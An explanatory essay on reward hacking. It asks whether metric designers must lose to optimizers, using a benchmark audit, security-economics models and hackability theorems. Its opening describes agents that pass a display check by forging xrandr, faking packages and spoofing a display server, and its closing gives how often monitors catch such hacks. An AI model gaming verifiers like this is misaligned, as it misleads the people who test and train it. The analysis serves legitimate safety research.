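# Finding one loophole versus closing them all: the asymmetry between optimizers and the designers of metrics

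## The argument and the terms it needs

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing what the people who set the task wanted. A common pessimistic argument is that the designers of the score will lose because they have to close every gap between the score and what they wanted, while the system has to find only one. The argument comes from software security, where people have long said the same about attackers and defenders. If it is right, nobody should put much trust in automatic tests of AI systems or in training that relies on them. But the argument combines several claims, and some are stronger than others.

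### The virtual display

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe a task from their audit of nearly 2,000 exercises for AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and edit files on a computer. A server with no monitor has to open web pages in a browser and take screenshots at three sizes (1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600 pixels). Because a browser needs a display to draw on, the agent must install a driver for a virtual display, which other programs treat as a monitor, and configure it to offer all three sizes. The agent passes if xrandr, a standard Linux tool for listing screen resolutions, lists all three.

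Agents passed the check in three ways without setting up a display. One was to build and install empty packages named after the required driver and utilities, so that the package manager listed everything as present. Another was to start a dummy process labelled as the display server and create marker files, so that the start-up script seemed to have worked. The bluntest was to replace xrandr with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

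Zhong and colleagues told the agents to look for shortcuts but did not show them the checking program's code. The example is therefore evidence that loopholes exist and that current models can find them, but it does not indicate how often a model would use one unprompted.

Now suppose the designer repairs the check. The repair that Zhong and colleagues suggest is to confirm that xrandr is a real binary, which stops the forged tool. The empty packages and the dummy process still get through. She could start with the packages instead and compare their contents with the official ones, and then the dummy process and the forged xrandr remain. Whichever trick she deals with, two are left. (The paper's running text sorts the tricks a little differently from its worked example, with one of them overwriting test files, but on either account there are three and they are independent.)

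### Terms

The *metric* is the measurable score used to train or judge a system, here a pass or a fail. It stands in for the *intention*, which is what the designer wanted the score to capture, here a display that a browser can use. The intention may not be written down, and few people setting this task would think to add "and do not forge xrandr". The *verifier* is the program that checks the work and assigns the score.

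An *optimizer* is any process that searches for high scores on a metric. Examples include the agent, the training that produced it, and a firm looking for the cheapest way to satisfy a regulator. A *loophole* is a way to score high on the metric while failing the intention, and *reward hacking* is an AI system's use of a loophole. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term nearly the same way, as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In software security, the counterpart of a loophole is a *flaw*, a bug that an attacker can use.

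A *patch* is a change to a metric or program that is meant to close one known loophole or flaw. A *class-wide fix* removes a whole kind of loophole or flaw at once, including instances nobody has found. For example, if the verifier used its own clean copy of xrandr instead of the one on the agent's machine, neither the forged script nor any other tampering with the agent's copy would fool it. Researchers can test how exploitable a verifier is by telling agents to cheat. The *attack success rate* is the share of these attempts in which the agent passes the verifier without doing the task.

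*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model tries many answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards the ones that score well. A loophole can do lasting damage here. If a verifier passes a forged xrandr in an exam, the result is one wrong mark, but in training the same pass also strengthens whatever in the model produced the forgery. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations that developers have to design training tasks carefully because models can otherwise converge on unintended solutions that score well.

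### Five premises

Set out in full, the pessimistic argument has five premises.

1. Any metric for a rich task has loopholes.
2. A strong optimizer will come upon one.
3. Closing the known loopholes leaves others.
4. One loophole is enough to defeat the metric.
5. Better tools for the designer do not help, because the optimizer improves too.

If premises 1, 2 and 4 hold, a strong optimizer will defeat the metric as the designer first wrote it. Premise 3 extends that to every repaired version, and premise 5 extends it to a future in which the designer has much more capable help. The conclusion is that no designer can make a metric safe by hunting for its loopholes, now or later.

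For premise 1, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm turned the brick over. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Even for a task this simple, it is easy to leave out a condition. Designers also rely on assumptions about the surroundings that they never state because they never think of them. The designers of a traffic-directing system, for instance, might assume that the routing software has no bugs, and a capable enough agent might find one.

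The word "rich" matters in that premise because some metrics have no loopholes, such as a test of whether a number is even or a verifier that fails everybody. The premise is interesting only for metrics that also accept honest work in its many forms. The designer must therefore avoid rejecting valid work while closing loopholes. Zhong and colleagues call a defence useless if it blocks every attack but also rejects valid solutions.

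Under Premise 2, whether a flaw in a metric is a loophole depends on the optimizer's ability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that even a slight error in the specification may let a very good algorithm find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A metric can therefore work well for years, partly because the optimizers are weak, and then fail against a stronger one even though nobody has changed the metric.

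The display task supports premise 3 less than it seems to. It has three known loopholes, so patching one leaves two, but nobody has shown that a fourth would remain after all three were patched. The argument depends on there being more loopholes than the designer has the time and money to patch. According to the survey *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, early computer security work was known as "penetrate and patch". Analysts searched for flaws and tried to remove them, and in most cases the job never ended. Some fixes introduced new flaws, and other flaws had to stay because the system could not run without them. That precedent is discouraging, but it comes from whole computer systems, and a verifier for one task can be much smaller.

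Whether one loophole is enough (premise 4) depends on how the score is used. One is enough to pass the display task. It may also be enough to spoil reinforcement learning, because training keeps rewarding the trick once the model has found it. In a benchmark that averages over several hundred tasks, one task with a loophole may barely change the average. Comparisons between models are more easily distorted, and NIST notes that where loopholes exist, the models that stick closest to the intent of the instructions come out worse.

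Premise 5 is the weakest as it stands. Both sides improve, but that does not settle which side gains more or whether the gap between them stays the same. Krakovna and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from agents' growing ability to find novel solutions, which is that researchers' ability to specify tasks correctly has to keep up. Designers might meet that condition. Someone who holds premise 5 believes they cannot, and needs a reason beyond the fact that AI systems are getting better.

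### Three things "asymmetry" can mean

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "asymmetry", which people use to make three different points, about logic, effort and information, often at the same time.

Of all the things the agent could do, let P be the set that pass the verifier and G the set that give the server's owners a working display. A loophole is a member of P outside G. The optimizer succeeds if there is at least one loophole, and the designer succeeds only if there are none, that is, if P ⊆ G. (She also wants G ⊆ P, or close to it, so that honest work passes.) The optimizer therefore has to establish a claim about some member of P, and the designer a claim about all of them. This is true of every metric, but it doesn't determine which task is harder. A claim about infinitely many cases can be easy to prove, as when a line of algebra shows that the sum of any two even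 numbers is even. Finding one example can be infeasible even when we know it exists, as with a pair of factors of a large composite number.

Effort here means the hours the optimizer must search to find one loophole, and the hours the designer must work until none is left that the optimizer could find. How the two compare depends on how many loopholes there are, whether both sides tend to find the same ones, and whether one fix can close a whole class of them. The comparison can differ from task to task and change as tools change. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) works through a hypothetical software case in which the attacker needs far less effort than the defender. The display task looks more even if we compare a single trick with its fix. Forging xrandr takes a few lines of code, and checking for the forgery probably does too, but the designer has to think of checking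 for it.

The optimizer and the designer also need different information. An optimizer can search using only the score, but the designer has to know what counts as a loophole, and that is sometimes hard to tell even with the case in front of her. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego brick with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and proved pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place such unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. NIST goes by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it. That rule is sensible, but it assumes the evaluator has a settled intent.

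The difficulty arises in ordinary tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026), the same research group's catalogue of exploits, includes a category for trivially simple methods that happen to pass. Some of those might count as good engineering if the brief were slightly different. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. They chose 12 over 10 to exclude a few submissions that had gained their speed by calculating less precisely, because those were "arguably legitimate".

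The *recognisable share* is the fraction of loopholes that the designer would identify as loopholes if someone showed them to her. For the virtual display, she would presumably recognise all three, since nobody who saw the forged xrandr would take it for a monitor. The share may be much lower for other metrics. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users arrive and are satisfied, and a designer would struggle to tell from the logs whether the system had served their preferences or changed them.

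Some of the information favours the designer. She knows, at least roughly, what she wanted, and she can keep the verifier's code to herself. But the agents in the display task found three ways past the verifier without ever seeing its code.

### Where the slogan comes from

The best-known wording of the asymmetry comes from a threat by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary group. On 12 October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and members of her cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party conference. Thatcher survived. The Journal recounts that the IRA claimed responsibility in a statement later that day. Mac Eoin, in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, an article in the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*, quotes the IRA's warning to Thatcher that "we only have to be lucky once- you will have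 to be lucky always". The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* has the same words, and adds that the bomb had been in room 629 for 24 days, on a long timer. A defender would have had to search that room during those 24 days, with no particular reason to pick it.

The man who planted it went to prison. Human attackers take a risk with every attempt, but a model in training loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can make thousands of them, so the slogan understates the optimizer's advantage in this respect.

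It is hard to establish whether security engineers took the idea from Brighton or arrived at it on their own. There is at least one link, since the attacker in Anderson's example works for the IRA and is trying to break into a British Army computer. Soon afterwards the idea appeared in *Writing Secure Code* (Howard and LeBlanc, 2003), a manual for programmers from Microsoft's own press, in a section titled "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". The section gives four principles, and the first restates the slogan in engineering terms: "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The others are that a defender can guard only against known attacks while the attacker probes for unknown ones, that the defender must be vigilant constantly while the attacker picks the moment, and that the defender has to play by the rules. Together the principles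 cover logic, cost and information without distinguishing between them.

The security researcher Fred Cohen was unimpressed when he reviewed *Writing Secure Code* in 2003. He asked what rules the principle about rules meant. He objected more seriously to the principle about known attacks, which he took as a symptom of working without a basis for design. He complained that chapter after chapter treated a single problem, the failure to keep data apart from the instructions that control a program, as many separate ones. A programmer who keeps the two apart has a defence against attacks she has never heard of. If Cohen was right, a defender can sometimes close all the loopholes without listing them.

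## The arithmetic of finding one flaw against finding them all

The slogan from Brighton doesn't specify how lopsided the contest is. The degree matters because a defender can hire enough people to put in twice the attacker's hours, but not a million times as many. Ross Anderson quantified the imbalance in 2001 with the example of an IRA attacker. One step of his arithmetic is wrong, but the corrected figures support his conclusion even more strongly.

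### A million bugs

Anderson supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000, with its 35 million lines of code, contains N = 1,000,000 bugs, and that random testing would take an average of M = 1,000,000,000 hours to find any particular one. The attacker has a day job and can test for only A = 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and can test for D = 10,000,000 hours a year. For simplicity, Anderson assumes that every bug would let the attacker in.

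In Anderson's example, there are a million bugs, and a tester has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding any given one in an hour, so a bug turns up about every 1,000 hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year therefore finds about one in his first year. Anderson writes that the defender finds 100,000 in the same year, which gives her a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. He says she will find it in ten years, but by then the attacker will have found nine more, and she is unlikely to know them all.

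The defender's figures do not follow from the inputs. At one bug per 1,000 hours, 10 million hours yield 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the million. To find 100,000, she would need 100 million hours a year. After ten years she would have found a little under 10% of the bugs, so the odds are about nine to one that she still wouldn't know the first bug the attacker found. A year later, Anderson repeated the example in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* without the percentages, writing only that a defender who spends even a million hours has very little chance of finding the attacker's bug in time, which is correct because her chance is 0.1%.

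The defender tests 10,000 times as much as the attacker and finds 10,000 bugs for his one, but he still gets in. His bug could be any of a million, and she has found too few of them to make much difference. Anderson allows that perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then the attacker needs just 100 volunteers to make up for it. A defender who relies only on testing therefore has aoserious disadvantage, though Anderson also saw better options, such as a single fix that removes many bugs at once.

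### What the defender has missed

Anderson's example covers one pair of budgets. To see how the result changes with other budgets, we need the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Anderson's 2001 paper does not give a formula for this number, so the derivation and the resulting figures are ours.

Each hour of testing misses a given flaw with probability 1 − 1/M. The chance that D hours all miss it is (1 − 1/M)^D, which for large M is very nearly e^(−D/M). By the same reasoning the attacker finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−A/M), which is close to A/M as long as A is much smaller than M. If the two searches are independent, we can multiply these probabilities and then multiply by the number of flaws:

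expected flaws only the attacker has = N × (1 − e^(−A/M)) × e^(−D/M) ≈ (AN/M) × e^(−D/M)

The first factor, AN/M, is the average number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share of them that the defender has missed. With Anderson's inputs, the attacker finds one flaw on average and the defender misses 99% of the flaws the attacker finds, so the attacker has an average of 0.99 flaws that the defender missed. That gives the attacker about a 63% chance of having at least one.

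To get the expected number below 0.05, which leaves the attacker about one chance in twenty, the defender needs D = M × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours. That is 3 million times the attacker's effort and 300 times her annual budget. At 2,000 working hours a year, she would have to employ 1.5 million testers for a year to hold off one part-time attacker.

The ratio of 3 million is dreadful for the defender, even though she does not have to find every flaw. After 3 billion hours she has found 95% of them, leaving 50,000. She is fairly safe because the attacker finds so few flaws that he will probably not hit one of those. To get the expected number left below one, she would need about 13.8 billion hours. The slogan that the defender must always be lucky therefore overstates her task against a weak attacker by a factor of more than four.

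The ratio of the defender's hours to the attacker's shrinks as the attacker does more testing. The formula is proportional to his hours but exponential in hers, so each time his hours double, she needs the same extra 0.7 billion hours. If he recruits enough friends to test for a million hours a year instead of a thousand, the hours she needs rise from 3 billion to 9.9 billion, about 10,000 times his. The imbalance is greatest when a lone attacker faces a program with a great many flaws, which is the case Anderson chose.

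### When both sides get faster

Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument was that better tools for the designer do not help, because the optimizer improves too. We can check this by multiplying both sides' hours in the formula by the same factor k. With Anderson's inputs, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found becomes k × e^(−k/100). The table gives the results, which are again this reference's own calculation.

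| Both sides' hours multiplied by | Attacker's hours | Defender's hours | Share of flaws the defender has found | Expected flaws only the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 million | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 37 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 95% | 15 |
| 650 | 650,000 | 6.5 billion | 99.8% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 billion | 99.995% | 0.05 |

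At first the attacker's gains grow almost in proportion to k, because the defender still misses nearly everything he finds. His advantage peaks at about 37 flaws when k = 100, where the defender's hours equal M. After that, she closes flaws faster than he finds new ones. He is worse off than at the start only once both sides are about 650 times as productive, and by k = 1,000 he has almost nothing.

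Premise 5 is therefore wrong in both directions in this model. Equal improvement does the defender real harm early on, but she wins in the long run. Someone who saw only the first hundredfold improvement would have good reason to be pessimistic, but would be wrong about the eventual outcome.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found the same shape in a slightly different model and asked when to expect it elsewhere. They count *zero days*, meaning flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. They measure effort in units that each yield one expected discovery, and write the attacker's expected number of zero days as

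E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is again what the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of flaws the defender has not found. Garfinkel and Dafoe simplify by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. They call the resulting pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

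The third assumption separates Garfinkel and Dafoe's model from a random search. A random tester keeps hitting flaws she already knows, whereas a tester in their model never does. If we put Anderson's numbers into their formula, the attacker's advantage peaks at 25 flaws when k = 50 and is gone at k = 100. Under random search, it peaks at k = 100. The rise and fall is therefore fairly robust, but the fall comes much later under random search, so a defender who can search systematically should do so.

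Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together sufficient for the pattern, though it can also arise without them. First, the defender must win at any point she fully covers, as she does when finding a flaw means closing it. Second, she must be able to cover every point if she invests enough. Third, if she invests less, the attacker must be likely to find a point she has left open. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed exactly when it succeeds at one or more points. They compare this to a wall along a border, which is worth far more than twice as much when it covers the whole border as when it covers half.

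The last condition is the same as premise 4, and real attacks do not always meet it. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which used four Windows zero days. In Anderson's example, the attacker has a 63% chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender has not found, but only about a 2% chance of knowing at least four. A designer who could force an optimizer to chain several loopholes would therefore be much better off, but in the virtual-display task any one of the three tricks was enough.

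The condition about covering every point is harder to be sure of. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it probably fails for a warship defending itself with interceptor missiles. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and too many in the air at once would get in each other's way. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many attacking missiles get through, at any scale. A metric could have the same problem. If a verifier passes a fixed share of bad attempts at random, an optimizer that makes more attempts gets more undeserved passes, and the defender never reaches the point where the curve turns down.

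### Searches that overlap and searches that leave gaps

Anderson's result depends on different testers finding different bugs. If the attacker and the defender tend to find the same ones, the defender removes the flaws the attacker would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that correlation between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender. They add that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by people working in their own ways, in which case automation would help the defender for a reason unrelated to speed.

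There is little evidence on how much the bugs found by attackers and defenders overlap. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an overlap of 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products, from a model that the security researcher Katie Moussouris was about to present. Model outputs like these are weak evidence. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have rediscovered any given vulnerability that defenders find, and they say the most sophisticated study of the question supports him but doesn't settle it. For software tested mostly by people, it seems reasonable to treat the two sides' discoveries as independent, as an approximation.

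The defender can fare worse than if the searches were independent, because testers concentrate on whatever interests them or suits their equipment. Anderson says it is well known that one person can test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second tester will then quickly find several bugs. Brady, Anderson and Ball explain in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that this happens because testing one part of a program, however thoroughly, does not remove bugs in the other parts.

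Even a small gap of this kind can erase the defender's advantage in the table. Suppose her tests never reach one tenth of the program. At k = 1,000 the attacker finds about 1,000 flaws, and a tenth of them are in the part she never tests, so he has about 100 that she lacks instead of 0.05. If he knows which tenth she misses and spends all his time there, he has nearly 1,000 that she lacks. (These figures, too, are this reference's own.) Flaws that the defender comes across but does not recognise have the same effect, since they stay in the program however long she tests.

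The attacker's freedom to choose where to strike is a separate matter, and Anderson gives it less weight than Howard and LeBlanc did. In the 2002 paper Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can mass against any bank while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. But concentrating on one area helps the attacker only if he is better than the defender at picking the areas with the most flaws. If the flaws are scattered at random, every area is as good as any other. He thought it mattered more that "a large number of low-probability bugs structurally favours attack over defence".

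### Flaws that are not equally hidden

In real programs, some bugs show up within minutes and others almost never do. Brady and colleagues built their model around this variation, which changes the equal-multiplier result more than any other correction.

In their model each bug has its own rate of discovery, E. The chance that it survives t tests is e^(−Et), so testers tend to find bugs with a high rate early, while those with a low rate remain longer. Brady and colleagues show that the overall failure rate of a large program falls only as C/t, rather than exponentially, where C is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. After a million hours, testers have found most of the bugs that take less than a million hours to appear, but a great many rarer ones remain and together still cause failures. This matches what safety engineers had already learned from experience,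 that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

A C/t decline requires the number of remaining bugs at each discovery rate ε to be proportional to 1/ε. Every tenfold band of difficulty then contains the same number of bugs, so as many take between a thousand and ten thousand hours to find as take between a million and ten million. Brady and colleagues found good agreement with records of bugs in commercial software that the IBM researcher E. N. Adams published in the 1980s, although the most easily found bugs followed a somewhat steeper curve.

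With this spread we can recalculate the attacker's advantage. For a flaw with rate ε, the attacker has found it with probability 1 − e^(−εA) and the defender has missed it with probability e^(−εD). Adding up over all the flaws gives

∫ (C/ε) × (1 − e^(−εA)) × e^(−εD) dε = C × ln(1 + A/D)

This reference's own calculation uses the distribution that Brady and colleagues derived. The answer depends only on the ratio A/D, so if both sides multiply their hours by k, the k cancels and the attacker's advantage stays the same, as stated in premise 5.

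Anderson had proved a closely related result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, which considers what happens when a company publishes its source code and so makes bugs easier for everyone to find. Attackers find flaws faster, but the defenders have been finding and removing them faster too, and the two effects cancel. The theorem holds when a system has enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random and someone fixes them at once. Anderson offers it mainly as a way to identify which departures from that ideal matter. Even in the ideal case, the two sides may not be evenly matched, because helping both equally preserves whatever lead the attacker already had.

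When some flaws are better hidden than others, the defender in this model needs fewer hours to reach moderate safety but far more to get close to certainty. To compare this case with equally hidden flaws, we can set C to about 10,000, so that the attacker again starts with one flaw that she lacks. She can then reduce the expected number of such flaws to 0.05 with 200 million hours of testing, compared with 3 billion if the flaws were equally hidden. Her early testing is especially effective because the flaws she finds first are the ones the attacker was most likely to find. After that, progress is slow, because she has to double her hours each time she wants to halve the expected number. Reducing it to one in a million would take 10 trillion hours, compared with about 14 billion for equally hidden flaws.

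The cancellation also assumes that both sides do all their testing at the same speed. Suppose a defender has been testing for nine years when a new attacker arrives, and both then get tools that make testing 1,000 times faster. Without the tools, the defender would have done ten years of testing by the end of the attacker's first year. With them, her first nine years add almost nothing to the testing she does in that year, and the attacker can expect to find about ten times as many flaws. A sudden jump in capability can therefore hurt a defender even where steady, equal progress would leave her no worse off. If the tools then stop improving and she keeps testing, she regains her position over the following years.

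For security flaws in particular, Anderson cites Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, in which the rate of discovery declined slowly, if at all. That is consistent with the C/t law, but the data are more than twenty years old and would also fit other slow declines. Brady and colleagues derive the law for programs whose possible inputs vastly outnumber the tests anyone could run. It doesn't cover a program small enough to test on nearly all its inputs, where the defender can run out of flaws to find. Unlike Windows, a verifier for a single task might be that small.

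### Slow repairs and new code

So far the defender has closed every flaw as soon as she found it, but in practice someone has to write the repair and others have to install it. Anderson recounts Adams's finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. If the defender in the original example had to find each flaw eight times before it was fixed, she would need about 13 billion hours to reach the 0.05 mark, compared with 3 billion with instant repair (by this reference's own calculation). Even in the corrected version she sends about 27 bug reports a day, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would have started deleting her messages unread.

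A repair protects only the customers who install it, and they have a reason to wait, because an update may stop a critical system from working. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They object more broadly that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes a defender who invests in security, and many companies barely do. For such a company, the k in the table applies only to the attacker, whose advantage grows. The designer of a metric is better placed, since she often runs the only copy of the verifier and can change it the day she learns of a loophole.

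Failed repairs matter less than new flaws. Brady and colleagues note that other researchers had proposed assuming that only 85% of repairs work. Under that assumption, the C/t law still holds with a different constant. Murphy and Stone point out that systems rarely stay the same, because vendors keep adding functions and changing the underlying code. Anderson expected new code to dominate a program's reliability, and thought many products might reach a rough balance in which each round of new code cancels the gains from the last round of fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism also depends on defenders finding flaws faster than programmers add them.

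The same simple model shows how that balance affects premise 5 (the calculation is this reference's own). Suppose again that all flaws are equally hidden, and that programmers add 10,000 new ones a year, about as many as Anderson's defender finds. The program then stays at a million flaws. If both sides become k times as fast, the number of flaws eventually falls to a million divided by k, where the defender's discoveries again match the additions. The attacker is then searching k times as fast among 1/k as many flaws, so he still finds about one a year that she does not know about.

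As k rises, she finds each flaw he has found sooner. This takes her 100 years on average at the original speed and about five weeks at k = 1,000. Five weeks may be too short for a spy who has to plan an operation around the flaw, but a model in training begins to benefit from a loophole as soon as it finds one.

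## How common loopholes are and how an optimizer finds them

Anderson could assume a million bugs, but nobody knows in advance how many loopholes a metric has. Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is only that a metric for a rich task has some, and premise 2 is that a strong optimizer will find one. A theorem from 2022 does not settle premise 1, although it seems to, and measurements made since then are more informative about both premises.

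### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to push a metric upwards without checking anything else. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the rule may involve chance. Every policy π earns an expected total J₁(π) on the metric, which they call the proxy reward, and an expected total J₂(π) on the true reward, which represents the designer's intention. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent has two policies π and π′ available such that

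J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. One reward may be trivial, meaning every policy gets the same total, or the two may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may involve chance), any metric that isn't constant and ranks policies even slightly differently from the intention is hackable, meaning it can go up while the true reward goes down. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only those that nearly always pick the same action.

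For a finite set of policies, the result is the opposite. Whatever the true reward, there is some metric that the agent cannot hack, even though the metric is neither trivial nor equivalent to that reward. This holds for agents that never act at random. However, the result only guarantees that such a metric exists, and the designer may have chosen a different one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the metric counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, the metric and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. To raise its score, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rooms that count, and it can give up at most the kitchen, so the total number of clean rooms never falls. If the metric counts only the attic, the pair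 is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the second result.

The metric that counts two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Suppose it cleans the attic and the kitchen each half the time. If it raises the attic to 51% and lowers the kitchen to 48%, its expected score rises by 0.01 and the expected number of clean rooms falls by 0.01. (These percentages are an illustration and do not come from the paper.) Using probabilities lets the robot trade a little of one room for a little more of another, and some harmful trade is available whenever the metric weights the rooms in different proportions from the owner.

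Even without chance, the designer may need to know her preferences quite precisely. Suppose she values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, and the metric gives one point for every room. With these values, the metric is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 to her, the metric becomes hackable, because the robot scores more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, but she prefers the kitchen.

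### Why the theorem does not establish premise 1

A hackable pair need not contain a loophole, meaning a high score for work that fails the intention. Imagine a verifier for the virtual-display task that rejects every forgery but also rejects honest work that uses any driver except the approved one. One agent always sets up a working display with a different driver and scores 0. Another installs the approved driver half the time and otherwise gives up, so it scores 0.5 on average while producing half as many working displays. The verifier and the intention therefore form a hackable pair, although the verifier's only flaw is that it is too strict.

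Skalse and colleagues make a related criticism of their own definition, calling it "arguably too strict". It treats the metric and the true reward symmetrically, so a complicated policy with a low score and excellent results is enough for a pair to count as hackable. They give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way, so an optimizer is unlikely to reach such a policy.

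The definition also doesn't account for how much harm is done. With the two-room metric, the owner can never lose as much as one whole room when the robot's score rises, but with the attic-only metric she can lose nearly two from a tiny increase. Both metrics are hackable over stochastic policies, but a sensible owner might accept the first and would certainly reject the second.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether an optimizer would reach the harmful policy, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect metrics for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. They also describe cases where the score and the true reward rose together for a long time before the true reward collapsed.

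### When the predictions are wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to errors in a *world model*, a program that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. Many agents plan or practise inside such a model. Even when the reward is exactly right, the predictions may be slightly wrong, as when a robot learns to walk in a simulator with faulty physics. The world model and the true environment form an exploitable pair if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality.

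The new paper proves that every imperfect world model is exploitable on any set of policies broad enough for the 2022 theorem to apply, unless the model is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. The 2022 theorem is a special case of this result. The paper also corrects the finite-set result, which fails in the degenerate case where all the policies' behaviour varies along a single line. World models have no comparable guarantee on finite sets, even with that case excluded.

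More usefully for the objection about size, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a limit on how bad a reversal can be. Let each step earn between 0 and 1, let H be the effective number of steps the agent plans over, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any action in any situation. Rearranging the paper's bound, the largest reversal is

ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

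So if one policy is better than another by more than ε in the world model, it cannot be worse by more than ε in reality. Small errors that do little damage in short tasks can ruin long ones, because ε grows as a share of the possible total. With an error δ of one in a thousand, ε is about 0.09 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, or 0.9%. It is 9% of the possible total over 100 steps and 50% over 1,000.

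These are worst cases, and a typical reversal may be much smaller. But δ is hard to keep small, because it depends on the single worst prediction. If a simulator is perfect except for one bug, where it predicts the wrong outcome with certainty, then δ = 1. The bound then offers almost no protection, and the optimizer may find that bug.

### An audit of 1,968 tasks

The theory does not predict how many loopholes real metrics have, so researchers have to examine the metrics themselves. Zhong and colleagues audited 1,968 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They found that 323 (16%) were hackable and collected 3,632 successful hacks.

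As in the virtual-display task, Bercovich and colleagues instructed the agents to look for shortcuts without access to the verifiers' code. They first ran more than 40,000 attempts with several models and versions of the instruction, which produced 395 candidate tasks. They then attacked the candidates more thoroughly with three leading models of early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

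The two papers from this project use slightly different task counts. The figure of 1,968 includes tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. Of the 1,860 distinct tasks, Bercovich and colleagues list 331 as hackable. By either count, between 16% and 18% of tasks are hackable. Across the five benchmarks, the share ranges from 13% for OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24% for Terminal-Bench-Pro.

An agent told to cheat sometimes does the task properly, so a language model judged the 4,848 runs that passed and classed 75% as hacks. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. If those 49 were a random sample, the true rate of false positives would probably be below about 6%, but they were just the first 49. The hand check also left out tasks on which the judge had found only honest passes, so it doesn't show how many hacks the judge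 missed.

The judge's task was easier than a monitor's would be in ordinary use. In a separate test, Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each run looked. With the agent's full reasoning visible, it caught 82% of hacks at a threshold that also flagged 5% of honest runs. When it was shown only the commands and their results, it caught 44%.

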